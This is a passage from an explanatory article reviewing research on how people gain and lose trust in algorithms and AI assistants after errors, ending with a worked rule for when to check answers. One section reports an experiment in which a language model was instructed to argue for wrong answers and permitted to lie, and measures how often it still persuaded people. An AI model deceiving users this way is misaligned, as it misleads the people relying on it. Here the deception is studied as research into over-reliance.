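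In the first experiment, one group practised predicting the percentiles of 15 students and saw the right answer after each one. A second group watched the model make 15 predictions, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own predictions or the model's on ten more students, at $1 for each prediction within five percentiles of the truth. In another version, participants chose between the model and an earlier participant. In the two remaining experiments, which were online, people predicted how American states ranked by number of departing airline passengers.

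The model was more accurate in all five experiments. People's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's in forecasts about students, and 90% to 97% larger in forecasts about states. Yet people who had seen the model's predictions were less likely to bet on it. The reported test statistics imply that in the first experiment, the share choosing the model was roughly 40 percentage points lower among people who had seen both forecasters than among people who had not seen the model. The gap was roughly 24 points when the rival was another participant and 15 points in the airline experiments. Across all five experiments, 83% of the people who saw both forecasters had seen the model do better.

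We can judge this choice by earnings, and the model would have earned people more. In the first experiment, it would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own predictions. Seeing the human forecaster make larger mistakes than the model did not significantly reduce the number of people who bet on the human.

However, these participants saw far more than one mistake. More than 80% of the model's predictions about students missed by over five percentiles, so someone who watched 15 of them saw about 12 misses. The model's advantage was also hard to see under the rule that determined pay. At the average rates, the model would have scored 2.7 hits in 15 predictions and the participant 2.1. If hits came independently, only about half the participants would have seen the model outscore them.

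### What people believed about the model

After choosing, participants estimated the model's accuracy and their own. The table compares some of these estimates with the results. The first two rows come from the first experiment and the others from the larger airline experiment, which had 1,036 participants.

| Estimate | People who had seen neither forecaster | People who had seen both | Actual result |
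|---|---|---|---|
| Model's predictions within five percentiles | 47% | 37% | 18% |
| Own predictions within five percentiles | 37% | 32% | 14% |
| States the model would rank exactly right, out of 50 | 30 | 16 | 6 |
| States they would rank exactly right, out of 50 | 17 | 9 | 2 |
| Model's average error, in ranks | 5.1 | 6.5 | 4.3 |
| Own average error, in ranks | 8.1 | 8.3 | 8.3 |

People who had seen neither forecaster greatly overestimated how many states the forecasting model would rank exactly right. Seeing its forecasts roughly halved the estimate, but it was still more than twice the true figure, so trust did not fall far enough on this measure. Under the Beta model, trust should drop by about this much if someone's prior counts as much as six or seven forecasts and they then see ten, about one of them exactly right. A prior that weak is reasonable for an unfamiliar formula.

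In their estimates of average error, however, people who had seen both forecasters judged the model too harshly. They thought it missed by 6.5 ranks on average, which was further from the truth than the guess of people who had seen neither. They still thought the model was more accurate than they were. Some of them may also have given these answers to justify a choice they had already made.

People's beliefs about accuracy therefore explain only part of their choices. In the larger airline experiment, some participants thought the model was more likely than they were to rank a state exactly right. Among them, 63% of those who had not seen the model perform bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had. So more than a third of those who had not seen the model make any mistakes still preferred their own forecasts, and seeing its mistakes raised that share by only eight percentage points.

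A preference for one's own judgement matters less in the experiment where the alternative to the model was another participant. Seeing the model's predictions lowered confidence in the model by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale, while seeing the other person's predictions lowered confidence in that person by about 0.2. But confidence in the model started higher, at 3.3 compared with 3.1 for the person, and confidence in each ended at 2.9.

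Someone who expects more of an informant should usually lose more trust when it errs. With a Beta prior equivalent to ten answers, one mistake lowers trust by 8.6 percentage points if it started at 0.95, and by 5.5 points if it started at 0.60. Trust falls further for someone who believes, as some people do, that a working machine never errs. Such a person may be reasoning correctly from a bad assumption, so anyone who suspects an overreaction to the mistake should first check whether the person's initial expectation was too high.

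Participants were also more lenient with people because they thought humans were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. This is often true, but nobody received feedback during the paid predictions, so people couldn't learn from their mistakes. Their average error in predictions about students was 26.6 percentiles, almost exactly the same as during practice.

### Later research on algorithm aversion

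Dietvorst and colleagues ran the larger airline experiment as a replication because some similar studies done before the first airline experiment had produced weaker results. The effect appeared again but was still much smaller than in the first experiment with students.

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), a follow-up by the same researchers, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. Slight control does not make a bad forecaster good, so people who accept the algorithm on these terms can't have thought it useless. They may instead have disliked handing over the whole decision.

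Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* describes a later explanation by Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti. They propose that people prefer human forecasters, who vary more than algorithms, because they will accept a higher risk of very bad forecasts for a better chance of very good ones. That may explain some choices, but it fits the 2015 results poorly, because participants in every group thought the model was more likely than the human to make a perfect prediction.

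Other researchers have found that people often prefer algorithms before they have seen them fail. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* (Han and Ko, 2025) cites experiments in which people gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm. It also cites a review of 80 studies in which aversion to algorithms varied with the algorithm, the task and the person. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) describes an experiment in which people evaluating answers to economic questions did not systematically favour the human ones.

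These results are evidence against a general dislike of algorithms, but not against the narrower claim that people overreact when an algorithm errs. Direct comparisons of reactions to AI and human errors have had mixed results. In the experiments on judging weight and attractiveness from pictures, an obvious error reduced reliance on an AI's advice more than reliance on a human expert's. Han and Ko made a similar comparison with financial advice and found no significant difference.

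### One bad investment recommendation

Han and Ko's main experiment came closer to testing a single mistake. They gave 294 South Korean adults with experience of investment funds three rounds of imaginary financial advice. Half read that the advice came from certified experts, and half that it came from an AI. The first recommendation turned out well for everyone. In the second round, 100 people received another good recommendation, while the other 194 learned that the recommended fund had lost money.

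Participants rated their trust on a seven-point scale after each round. The bad recommendation lowered their trust by about 0.95 points relative to that of participants who kept getting good advice. Ratings of satisfaction and willingness to keep using the adviser also fell.

Trust in the human experts fell about as much as trust in the AI, and the difference was not statistically significant, although the researchers conclude that trust in AI is especially sensitive to errors. With 97 people in each group that received bad advice, the experiment could have missed a modest difference, but it does not support the idea that people lose much more trust in an AI than in a person after one bad recommendation. Rated trust in the AI also stayed slightly higher than in the human experts over the three rounds.

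Han and Ko call the fall "disproportionate" because the statistical effect was large. But an effect size only measures a difference relative to the variation between people, and the experiment had no benchmark for how big the difference should have been.

A fund's loss may justify only a small drop in trust, because good advisers also recommend funds that lose money. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a good adviser's choices lose money 40% of the time and a poor adviser's 50%. A client who is 80% sure the adviser is good should be 76% sure after one loss. A fall in trust of almost a point on a seven-point scale looks excessive by comparison, but nobody knows how many points of rated trust correspond to four percentage points of probability. Participants may also have taken the bad result as a sign of something worse than bad luck.

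People who knew more about finance reacted more strongly to the bad recommendation and recovered more afterwards. They may have paid closer attention to results in general. A better ability to tell bad advice from bad luck would not explain the stronger reaction, because it should have made them react less to one loss.

### Mild and serious mistakes, early and late

Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, varied how serious an AI's single mistake was and when it happened. Their 364 participants imagined looking for either security threats for the military or social media images that could harm children. Each watched an AI classify 14 images. In most groups, the AI wrongly flagged one harmless image as dangerous, either the first, the last or one in between. The researchers chose the images so that some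 of these false alarms would seem serious and others mild. Each of the 16 groups had about 23 people.

At the end, participants rated their trust from 1 to 5. The average was 3.03 in the groups assigned to serious mistakes and 3.27 in those assigned to mild ones. Trust was lowest, at 2.72, when a serious mistake came last, compared with 3.35 when a mild one did. Individual groups differed significantly only in the military version. One participant said the AI had "'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one."

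The experiment had no benchmark for these ratings and collected no ratings before the mistake, so it can't show that trust fell. Under the Beta model, trust might have risen. Someone who starts with a trust of 0.90 and a prior worth ten answers should end at 0.92 after 13 right answers and one wrong one, compared with 0.96 after 14 right ones.

Comparing early and late mistakes tests whether people are consistent. If the AI's accuracy is fixed, a mistake should count the same wherever it comes, because everyone who saw a mistake also saw 13 right answers. Average trust was 3.11 when the mistake came first and 3.01 when it came last. This small difference is reasonable if the AI's accuracy may have changed. For example, a user who lets old evidence fade by 5% with each new answer should end up estimating the AI's accuracy at 0.93 if the mistake came first and 0.90 if it came last.

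It is harder to judge whether people overreact when the mistake is serious. A false alarm that could get someone killed is a good reason to want a human check, even if the AI is almost always right. Participants who gave a low rating after such a mistake may have been considering whether they would rely on the AI, and may not have underestimated its accuracy. One wrote, without contradiction, that the AI was accurate overall but that its mistakes were "serious and unacceptable".

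A University at Buffalo study also found that people react very differently to small and large mistakes. Manne (2025) reports in *UB study finds framing can boost employee confidence in AI* that more than 300 working adults read about an AI that made no errors, minor errors or major errors at work. Some read that the AI was highly competent, and others read a neutral description. People tended to forgive minor errors, especially when they had read that the AI was competent, but that description did not preserve their trust after a major error.

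This study had no benchmark either, and its result could be reasonable. A description is weak evidence about an AI, and one serious failure may well outweigh it. Trust would then fall more among people who had read the flattering description, because it started higher. Major errors may also be stronger evidence of a poor system than minor ones, although, as with silly mistakes, that depends on how often better and worse systems make them.

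Findings on the timing of errors are inconsistent. Indiana University's *Reducing Polarization through Generative AI* describes research in which early errors did more damage than later ones, while Freel and colleagues found the opposite. In a student experiment presented by the Berlin University Alliance, people rated an AI as less trustworthy after a late error than after an early one, but the weight they gave its advice did not differ significantly.

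Both patterns make sense. A first mistake comes when the user knows least about the AI, so it should lower trust more at that moment. A last mistake isn't followed by right answers that could restore trust before the researcher measures it. An experiment that measures trust immediately after each error may therefore find that early errors matter more, while one that measures it only at the end may find that late errors do. To tell how much trust people lost and how much they regained, researchers have to measure it repeatedly.

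### Whether trust comes back

In *The Trust Recovery Journey*, Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024) examined how the timing of errors affects people's willingness to follow AI advice. Pareek and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, noted that better accuracy often fails to fully restore trust, and that it can help only if users can notice the improvement.

In Han and Ko's experiment, trust recovered within one round. About half of the people who had received the bad recommendation then read an explanation of the loss. Their average trust rose from 4.50 after the first round to 4.75 after the third. Among those who read no explanation, it rose from 4.55 to 4.73. Among people who received only good advice, it rose from 4.60 to 4.88, an increase at most about a tenth of a point larger than in the groups that had seen the mistake.

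Han and Ko say the explanation sped up the recovery in trust. But the two groups began and ended at nearly the same levels, so most of the difference between them must come from the second round, when they rated their trust before anyone had read an explanation. Whatever caused the recovery, the fall in trust was large but short-lived.

Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, found a more lasting loss after many errors. Their 131 participants first classified 216 images without help. Some judged whether pictures were real or made by AI, and others sorted geometric shapes into two types by rules they had to work out. In a second session, they classified the images again with advice that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers made the advice right about 90% of the time for the first 72 images, then 75%, 60% and 45% of the time in successive blocks of 24, and 90%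 again for the last 72.

Participants rated their trust five times during the second session. Trust changed little when accuracy first dropped to 75%, but it was lower after the blocks at 60% and 45%, and it stayed low even after the advice improved again. People seem to have tolerated a moderate rise in errors and reacted only when the advice became very poor. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that one mistake ruins an AI's reputation.

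People's behaviour recovered fully after the period of poor advice. Without the AI's advice, their ability to tell the two kinds of image apart averaged 0.95 on a standard measure of discrimination. With it, they scored 2.0 at first, about 1.35 while the advice was poor, and 2.0 again afterwards. They also said they were using the advice as much as before.

The lower ratings may also have been justified. Peters and Scharlau did not set a benchmark for them, but the planned accuracy rates provide one. A user who counted all the advice so far should have estimated the AI's accuracy at 90% after the first 72 images, 75% after the poor period and 80% at the end. A user who assumed the AI's accuracy was fixed would therefore have been right not to return to the original level of trust. A full recovery would make sense only for a user who thought the cause of the poor advice had gone away, and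 participants had no explanation of why the advice got worse or why it later improved.

Half the participants had also read instructions to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. The instructions didn't improve their results. These participants gained slightly less from good advice, and there was at most slight evidence that bad advice hurt them less. Participants overall accepted about 45% of the wrong advice and 86% of the right advice, so following bad advice was a more obvious problem than rejecting good advice.

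The betting experiments can't show whether algorithm aversion lasts. Participants chose once whether to rely on the model for all the paid forecasts, and got no feedback on its accuracy as they went. A person who rejects an AI for a whole series of questions may lose more from a brief drop in trust than someone who can return to it at the next question.

Other research with an explicit benchmark for beliefs gives little sign that people overreact. The adults who reported probabilities to Biswas and colleagues changed their estimates about half as much as Bayes's rule prescribes. *Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations* (2025) used a computational model to show that people's willingness to agree with a deepfake-detecting AI depended on a changing level of trust, which reflected how good they expected the AI to be. Such a model can describe how fast people update, but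 judging whether that is too fast requires knowing how firm their expectations should have been.

The best evidence of overreaction comes from the choices of people who had watched a simple statistical model make many mistakes. Experiments with a single mistake found either a clear fall in rated trust or lower trust after some kinds of mistake, but none established how large a reaction was warranted. Most measurements also came from one sitting of an hour or less. To find out whether one mistake makes people abandon a good assistant, researchers would have to follow its users for weeks and compare those who happened to see a mistake with those who didn't.

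## Evidence that adults forgive an AI's mistakes too easily

Other experiments have found adults relying on an AI that is wrong most or all of the time. This looks like the opposite of algorithm aversion, but it can happen either because users don't notice the mistakes or because they notice them and forgive too easily. If an assistant says the Suez Canal opened in 1859, a user who doesn't know the date will believe it and trust the assistant as much as before. A user is over-forgiving only if they know that 1859 is wrong and still trust the assistant more than the evidence supports.

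To tell the two apart, researchers have to control whether people find out that the AI was wrong. They also have to consider what else people could have relied on, because a user who has caught a mistake may reasonably keep using an assistant that still knows more than they do.

### Five conversations with an adviser

Jones and colleagues published their hypotheses in advance, then ran four experiments that varied whether people found out. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and said how confident they were. One question was whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone in a canoe moves a rock from the canoe into the pool. (It falls.) The students in the first two experiments got 49% right, about what guessing would produce.

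Participants then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor", for up to five minutes each, and could change their answer after each conversation. The advisor was a language model that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer and allowed to lie. In the first four conversations, a helpful advisor argued for the right answer and an unhelpful one argued for the wrong answer. In the fifth, the advisor always disagreed with the participant's original answer. Some participants saw the right answer as feedback after every conversation, and others did not.

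The table shows how often the assistant won the fifth conversation. The first row comes from Experiment 1, the second from Experiment 2 and the last two from Experiment 3.

| Question in the fifth conversation | Feedback | After four right answers | After four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One they were unsure of | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| One they were unsure of | No | 90% | 89% |
| The one they were most confidently right about | Yes | 67% | 21% |
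| The one they were most confidently right about | No | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, an assistant that had been wrong four times was about as persuasive as one that had been right four times (the difference between 48% and 38% was not statistically significant). These participants mostly failed to notice the mistakes, so their continued reliance wasn't a case of forgiving too easily.

In Experiment 3, feedback roughly halved the success of the unhelpful assistant, but it also made people much more likely to accept the helpful assistant's fifth answer, which was wrong. 67% of people gave up a correct answer for it. They had good reason to trust the assistant, because feedback had confirmed its first four answers.

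### Four exposed mistakes

The first row shows the most plausible case of over-forgiveness. After seeing the assistant get four out of four questions wrong, 61% of participants still adopted its next answer.

Part of the 61% has nothing to do with trust. People had been unsure of these questions, with an average confidence of 21% on a scale where 0% meant having no idea which answer was right. Someone with no idea would choose the other answer half the time on a second try, even without advice. Jones and colleagues calculated that people would have switched about 40% of the time by chance. The actual rate was about 21 percentage points higher, in a group of only 37 people.

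Whether people should have followed the assistant depends on how firm their trust was at the start. A confidence of 21% on this scale means that a person thinks their own answer has about a 60% chance of being right. With two possible answers, they should switch if they think the assistant is more likely than that to be right. Under the Beta model, someone who began with a trust of 0.90 and a prior worth ten answers would have a trust of 0.64 after four mistakes, and should still switch. With a prior worth five answers, their trust would fall to 0.50, and they should keep their own answer. With the same initial trust, they should switch only if the prior is worth more than about eight answers.

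A prior that firm is hard to justify here. In the instructions, the researchers did not name the adviser or say that it was an AI, and they warned that it might be wrong. Four mistakes in a row also suggest a problem with the adviser beyond bad luck, a possibility the Beta model does not account for. So some of these people probably did forgive too much. But they also had reason to doubt themselves, because feedback had shown them that two of their own four most confident answers were wrong. The researchers had picked the questions to produce that result.

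The same complication affects the 21% who gave up a confident, correct answer in Experiment 3. Their confidence had averaged 95%, which would rule out switching if it were justified. But people were overconfident across the experiments, and 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

### The effect of the first exposed mistake

The first four conversations of Experiment 1 give some idea of how quickly people lost trust in the unhelpful assistant. When it disagreed with people in the first conversation, it changed their minds 56% of the time. By the fourth, after three exposed mistakes, this had fallen to 35%. That is an average drop of seven percentage points per mistake, but the average doesn't show whether the first mistake reduced trust more than the later ones.

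A third group had a mixed assistant that was right in two of the first four conversations. It won 77% of disagreements in the first conversation and 54% in the fourth, when people had seen only one or two mistakes. This suggests early mistakes may count for more, as they should if people start with little evidence. But each percentage comes from only about 20 people, and the mixed assistant was sometimes arguing for the truth.

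The unhelpful assistant won 61% of the fifth conversations after the fall to 35%, but trust had not necessarily recovered. People had been very sure of their answers to the first four questions and were unsure of the fifth, and the same low trust can be enough to change a guess but not a firm opinion.

Experiment 1 used OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which the company has since withdrawn. In a later experiment with GPT-5, participants still sided with an assistant that had been right in two of four conversations in 55% of their final disagreements with it, so people's readiness to follow an AI that makes mistakes is not limited to the older model.

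### Mistakes that people suspect

People may also suspect that the assistant is wrong without being able to confirm it. In Experiment 3, participants without feedback accepted the assistant's answer in 81% of early disagreements when it was right and in 48% when it was wrong. They could often resist a false argument on a subject they felt sure about. Yet by the fifth conversation, the assistant that had been making those false arguments was no less persuasive than the other assistant.

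In Experiment 2, people who received no feedback said the unhelpful assistant had been wrong more often than the helpful one, with ratings of 4.0 and 3.0 on a seven-point scale. Jones and colleagues worry that people who notice an AI's errors do not become sceptical of the AI until an authority confirms them.

That may be too harsh. A disagreement is good evidence against the assistant only if the person is usually right, and on these questions even participants' confident answers were often wrong. It was therefore sensible for a participant to conclude only that either they or the assistant was mistaken. The same response would be a serious failing in a historian who catches an assistant misdating the Suez Canal.

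*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (DGP stands for "data-generating process") reports a 2026 experiment in which people judged images with recommendations from an AI. The researchers looked at cases where the AI contradicted someone's extreme belief and the person barely changed it, which suggests that they thought the AI was obviously wrong. On the next image, people changed their belief in 10.7% of cases, compared with 22.0% at other times. But most of that gap came from differences between people and between images. After adjusting for these, the difference was less than one percentage point, too small to distinguish from zero. An apparent blunder therefore did little to make people ignore the AI's next recommendation.

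### Human advisers

In their fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues compared GPT-5 with human advisers. These advisers were other participants, who argued for whichever answer the researchers assigned them. Everyone received feedback. The AI persuaded people in 83% of conversations and the humans in 65%.

When the adviser was right half the time, the AI won 74% of disagreements in the first conversation and 55% in the last, while the humans went from 50% to 45%. When the adviser had been right every time, the AI won 90% of final disagreements and the humans 51%. So people responded to the AI's mistakes, apparently more than to a person's, but they started out so easily persuaded by the AI that even with a poor record it was still about as persuasive as a person with a perfect one.

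This study doesn't cleanly test whether people forgive machines more than humans, because participants didn't know which kind of adviser they had. Nearly all of those talking to the AI guessed correctly, but about half of those talking to a human also thought it was an AI, and these guesses made no significant difference to whether they were persuaded. The AI's messages were also about four times as long as the humans', and it used mathematics in 59% of conversations, compared with 13% for the humans. A human adviser who is right but explains the answer badly may persuade few people.

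### Error or deceit

The participants in Experiment 1 recognised that the unhelpful assistant was often wrong but couldn't tell why. On a seven-point scale, they gave an average rating of 5.7 to the explanation that it had made errors and 5.9 to the correct explanation, that someone had instructed it to argue for wrong answers.

The distinction should have affected what they did next because, as in the sticker game, an informant who always points to the wrong one of two options reveals the right one. The four wrong answers were more likely to come from deceit than from guessing, since a guesser would get all four wrong once in 16 attempts, while an assistant told to mislead would do so every time. But the questions were chosen because people often get them wrong, so an honest assistant with the same misconceptions as the students might also have failed all four.

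Participants also rated the two explanations separately, so some may have believed both. Still, the ratings show that four exposed mistakes did not lead people to settle on deceit as the explanation. A user who assumes that a misleading assistant is only making errors will keep listening to the arguments that mislead them.

### Wrong answers about films

A much larger set of experiments shows how far people will follow an AI when nothing exposes its mistakes. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Participants could always decline to answer. Some could also see advice from Step 3.5 Flash, a language model the researchers chose because it got these questions wrong almost every time.

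In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the time, and people with it 6%. Across all groups with no money at stake, access to the AI cut the share of correct answers from 27.5% to 9.2%. The AI's wrong answers must therefore have replaced some answers that people would have got right, as well as filling gaps. Confidence rose from 30 to 76 on a scale of 0 to 100 in the one experiment that measured it.

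Financial incentives helped a little. When people in that experiment earned 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, they consulted the AI on an average of 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4, and got 17% right instead of 10%. They still almost never declined to answer. That made sense given their beliefs, because they thought their answers were very likely to be right, and answering earns money on average whenever an answer is more likely to be right than wrong.

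These participants received no feedback, so the experiments show that people missed the AI's mistakes, but not whether they would have forgiven them. People misjudged how reliable the AI was to begin with. They could not have known that the researchers had picked questions it was likely to get wrong, and for most factual questions, trusting a language model over a vague memory would be reasonable. Marcoccia and colleagues found that some stronger models often answered all but the hardest of the six questions correctly. But users could still have doubted that a program trained largely on text would know the colour of a cartoon turtle.

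### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands part of a task to a tool such as a calculator but keeps thinking about the result. They tested for cognitive surrender with seven questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

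In their first experiment, 359 people answered the questions, two thirds of them with a version of ChatGPT available. For each question, the researchers had set it at random to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one. People consulted it on just over half the questions. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they gave its answer 80% of the time. Accuracy was 46% without the AI, 71% when it was set to be right and 32% when it was set to be wrong.

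The 80% overstates how much people surrendered, because many would have given the AI's wrong answer anyway. Without the AI, they were wrong more than half the time. The fall in accuracy is a better guide. Having access to a faulty AI lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points, although people consulted it on only 53% of those questions. If access made no difference on the other questions, consulting the faulty AI lowered accuracy by about 27 points, which is still a large effect.

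As in the film experiments, people had no feedback. Those with the AI were more confident than those without it, and their confidence did not fall significantly as the number of wrong answers rose, so they seem not to have noticed the errors.

Shaw and Nave's third experiment exposed the AI's mistakes to about half of its 450 online participants, who learned after each question whether they had answered correctly and earned money for each right answer. When they consulted the AI and it was wrong, they rejected its answer 42% of the time, compared with 20% in the group without money or feedback. They were also slightly more likely to accept its right answers, so they were telling good advice from bad rather than just turning against the AI.

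The other 58% of the time, they still followed the wrong answer. Some of this looks like over-forgiveness, but the experiment can't show how much. The AI was wrong on about three of the six questions where participants could use it, so about a third of its wrong answers were the first a participant could have seen, before any mistake was exposed. The AI was also right about half the time, while the comparison group averaged 42% correct without it, so a weak reasoner could know about the mistakes and still sensibly take its advice.

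Money and feedback raised accuracy on questions with a faulty AI from 31% to 46%, but this improvement may not have come from reduced trust. Accuracy on questions without AI also rose, from 42% to 64%, so people may have rejected more wrong answers mainly because they worked harder and found the right ones themselves. Shaw and Nave introduced the money and the feedback together, so their results don't show what feedback alone would have done.

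### When people overreact and when they underreact

Differences between the experiments explain much of the apparent conflict with the evidence of overreaction, the most important being whether people found out about the mistakes. They did in the betting and investment experiments, but most of the strongest evidence that people trust AI too much comes from experiments without feedback, which can't show how people respond to a mistake they know about. The two findings are compatible because the same person could believe twenty mistakes without noticing them, then stop using the assistant after catching one.

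People also differed in whether they had a view of their own to rely on. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, the surer people were of their answer, the harder they were to persuade. When they were unsure of it, most followed even an assistant they knew had been wrong four times. The forecasters in the betting experiments were also unsure of their forecasts, but they had just made a series of them and could be paid for making more. A user who asks about a treaty they know only by name has no comparable judgments of their own to use instead of the AI's answer.

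A chatbot can also persuade people by giving reasons, whereas a statistical model gives only a number, and people can judge it only by its record. Someone who finds the chatbot's reasons convincing may accept its answer without trusting the chatbot at all. Jones and colleagues tested this by replacing some conversations with a one-line hint that stated an answer. After four exposed mistakes, the hint persuaded 6% of people and the conversation persuaded 21%. After four right answers, the hint persuaded 25% and the conversation 67%.

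Judging each argument on its merits would be a good policy if people could tell good arguments from bad ones, but they could do so only to some extent, and mainly when they were already sure of the right answer. The researchers estimate that for people with 90% confidence in their answer, the AI was about 17 percentage points more persuasive when it argued for the truth. For people with 50% confidence, the difference was about one point. So the AI's arguments can most easily lead unsure users to disregard its record, even though they are the users who most need that record to protect them.

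The results also depend on whether a study measures people's ratings or their behavior. In Experiment 1, people who had seen four mistakes rated their likelihood of following the assistant's advice in a real situation at only 2.5 out of 7, yet most had just followed it. When the advice in the image-sorting experiment improved again, people's use of it recovered but their ratings stayed low.

But choices don't always look more forgiving than ratings. In the betting experiments, people had to choose one forecaster for a series of forecasts, whereas chatbot users decide separately about each answer. Suppose one mistake lowers a user's trust in an assistant from 0.90 to 0.60. If they must choose one source for the next ten questions, they will prefer a colleague who is right 70% of the time. If the colleague is away and the user's own answer would be a guess, they will follow the assistant. The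 same trust of 0.60 therefore looks like aversion in the first case and forgiveness in the second.

Averages can also combine people who react strongly with people who don't react at all. In the experiment with three tasks, where feedback exposed every mistake, Biswas and colleagues found that counting only the reports that changed raised the average adjustment from about half of what Bayes's rule prescribes to 95% of it. The overall average is therefore a poor description of most people, who after an answer either left their estimate unchanged or moved it a good deal further than the average suggests. The 95% figure doesn't prove that the people who changed their estimates were reasoning correctly, because counting only changed reports leaves out the smallest adjustments.

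## What to do after seeing an AI make a mistake

A user who has lowered their trust in an assistant by the right amount still has to decide whether to accept its next answer, check it or ask someone else.

### When an answer is worth checking

Suppose a check costs c and always finds the error if there is one, and an unchecked error costs L. If p is the user's trust in the answer, accepting it unchecked costs L with probability 1 − p, for an average loss of (1 − p)L. Checking costs c every time. The user should therefore check when

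(1 − p)L > c

which is the same as checking when trust is below 1 − c/L.

Suppose a check takes one minute and a mistake lowers trust from 0.95 to 0.90, as it would under the Beta model with a prior worth 18 answers. The table gives the expected loss from not checking, in minutes.

| Cost of an unchecked error | Trust of 0.95 | Trust of 0.90 | When to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.25 | 0.5 | Neither before nor after the mistake |
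| 15 minutes | 0.75 | 1.5 | Only after the mistake |
| 100 minutes | 5 | 10 | Both before and after the mistake |

A small, correct change in trust can therefore change behaviour a great deal or not at all. Whether someone starts checking every answer after one mistake or carries on as before, their change in trust may be correct. In the 15-minute case, the user can stop checking after ten right answers in a row, when the expected loss drops just below a minute. Trust would take 19 right answers to return to 0.95.

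The rule accounts only for how a check helps with the current answer. A check also adds to the AI's track record, so it's worth checking slightly more often than the rule implies, especially after a company replaces the model.

### A paralegal finds an invented case

Suppose a paralegal asks an AI assistant to summarise the court decisions on when a landlord may keep a tenant's deposit. The summary cites twelve cases. The paralegal looks one up and finds that it doesn't exist. The figures in this example are made up.

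Trust in the assistant's next citation falls from 0.95 to 0.90, as before, and the assistant's apology should barely change that. The other eleven citations in the summary deserve somewhat less trust than that, because an assistant that lacked the facts for one case may have lacked them for others and invented those too. The paralegal can test this by turning on web search and asking again in a new conversation.

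If the summary is for a court filing, the paralegal should have planned to look up all twelve citations from the start, whether or not the AI had made a mistake. Looking up a case takes a minute, while a false one in a filing might lead to 50 hours (3,000 minutes) of work and embarrassment. Even with a trust of 0.99 in each citation, the expected loss from not checking it would be 30 minutes. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) notes that courts in several jurisdictions have punished lawyers for filing invented citations, treating them as the lawyers' failure to verify. If the paralegal is only gathering ideas, and a false lead would waste 15 minutes, the mistake is a reason to start looking up citations and continue until ten in a row are real.

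If the summary's conclusion needs four of the cited cases to be real, and errors are independent, the chance that all four are real falls from 0.81 to 0.66, a much larger drop than for any single citation. Once the paralegal has confirmed the four cases, the only remaining question is whether the conclusion follows from them. The assistant can work on that question from the text of the judgments, which is a different task from recalling citations. If the correlation r between the two tasks is 0.2 and the paralegal is equally unsure about both, trust in the reasoning should fall by one point.

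The same afternoon, the paralegal asks the assistant for a short program to add up the hours in a spreadsheet. With the same r, trust in the program falls from 0.95 to 0.94. Comparing a few totals by hand takes a minute, and finding an error later would take 15 minutes. Skipping the check loses an expected 0.9 minutes, which is less than the minute it takes, so the paralegal can keep using such programs without checking them, as before.

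Switching to another company's assistant for the next set of citations may help the paralegal only slightly. Suppose the paralegal trusted both assistants equally before the mistake but has little experience with the rival, so that r between them is 0.6. Trust in the rival's citations should then fall to 0.92. In a list of 20 citations, the paralegal should expect 1.6 false ones from the rival and two from the first assistant, and would have to look up all 20 for a court filing either way.

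The rival could also check the first assistant's citations. A check that finds only a fraction d of errors saves d(1 − p)L on average. In the private notes, if asking the rival takes half a minute and finds half the false citations, it saves 0.75 minutes, for a net gain of 0.25 minutes. Looking up the case takes one minute and saves 1.5, for a larger net gain of 0.5 minutes. In the court filing, asking the rival would miss half the errors, leaving an expected loss of 150 minutes per citation.

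### How users adjust to invented facts

Many people already check AI answers more carefully when the stakes are higher. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) reports an online survey that asked 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, open-ended questions about ChatGPT. Five had never used such a program. Among the rest, 49% said invented facts had not changed their trust, 20% said their trust had fallen slightly and 31% said it had fallen a lot. About half said they checked answers selectively, 38% always and 11% never.

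Someone who already expected AI to invent facts isn't being too forgiving if their trust stays the same after seeing an example, and 82% of participants knew that AI does this. Other participants lost trust when the survey showed them an example, and one wrote, "Damn, now I have even less trust." A single example chosen by researchers can't show how often such errors happen, but a large drop in trust is reasonable for someone who thought AI never made them.

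One participant said they trusted ChatGPT's information completely when a mistake wouldn't matter, but only 70% to 80% when the answer had to be right. Taken literally, this confuses trust with reliance. Another participant came close to following the checking rule. They said they checked more when an error would do more harm, when the answer seemed illogical, and when they knew too little to judge it.

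People may not check AI answers the way they say they do. Some people who claimed to check everything also admitted accepting ChatGPT's summaries uncritically. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 American users. Only 14 said they always checked, and 39 said they never did. About 81% had noticed a false or inaccurate answer in the previous month, so mistakes are routine for most users.

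### General warnings

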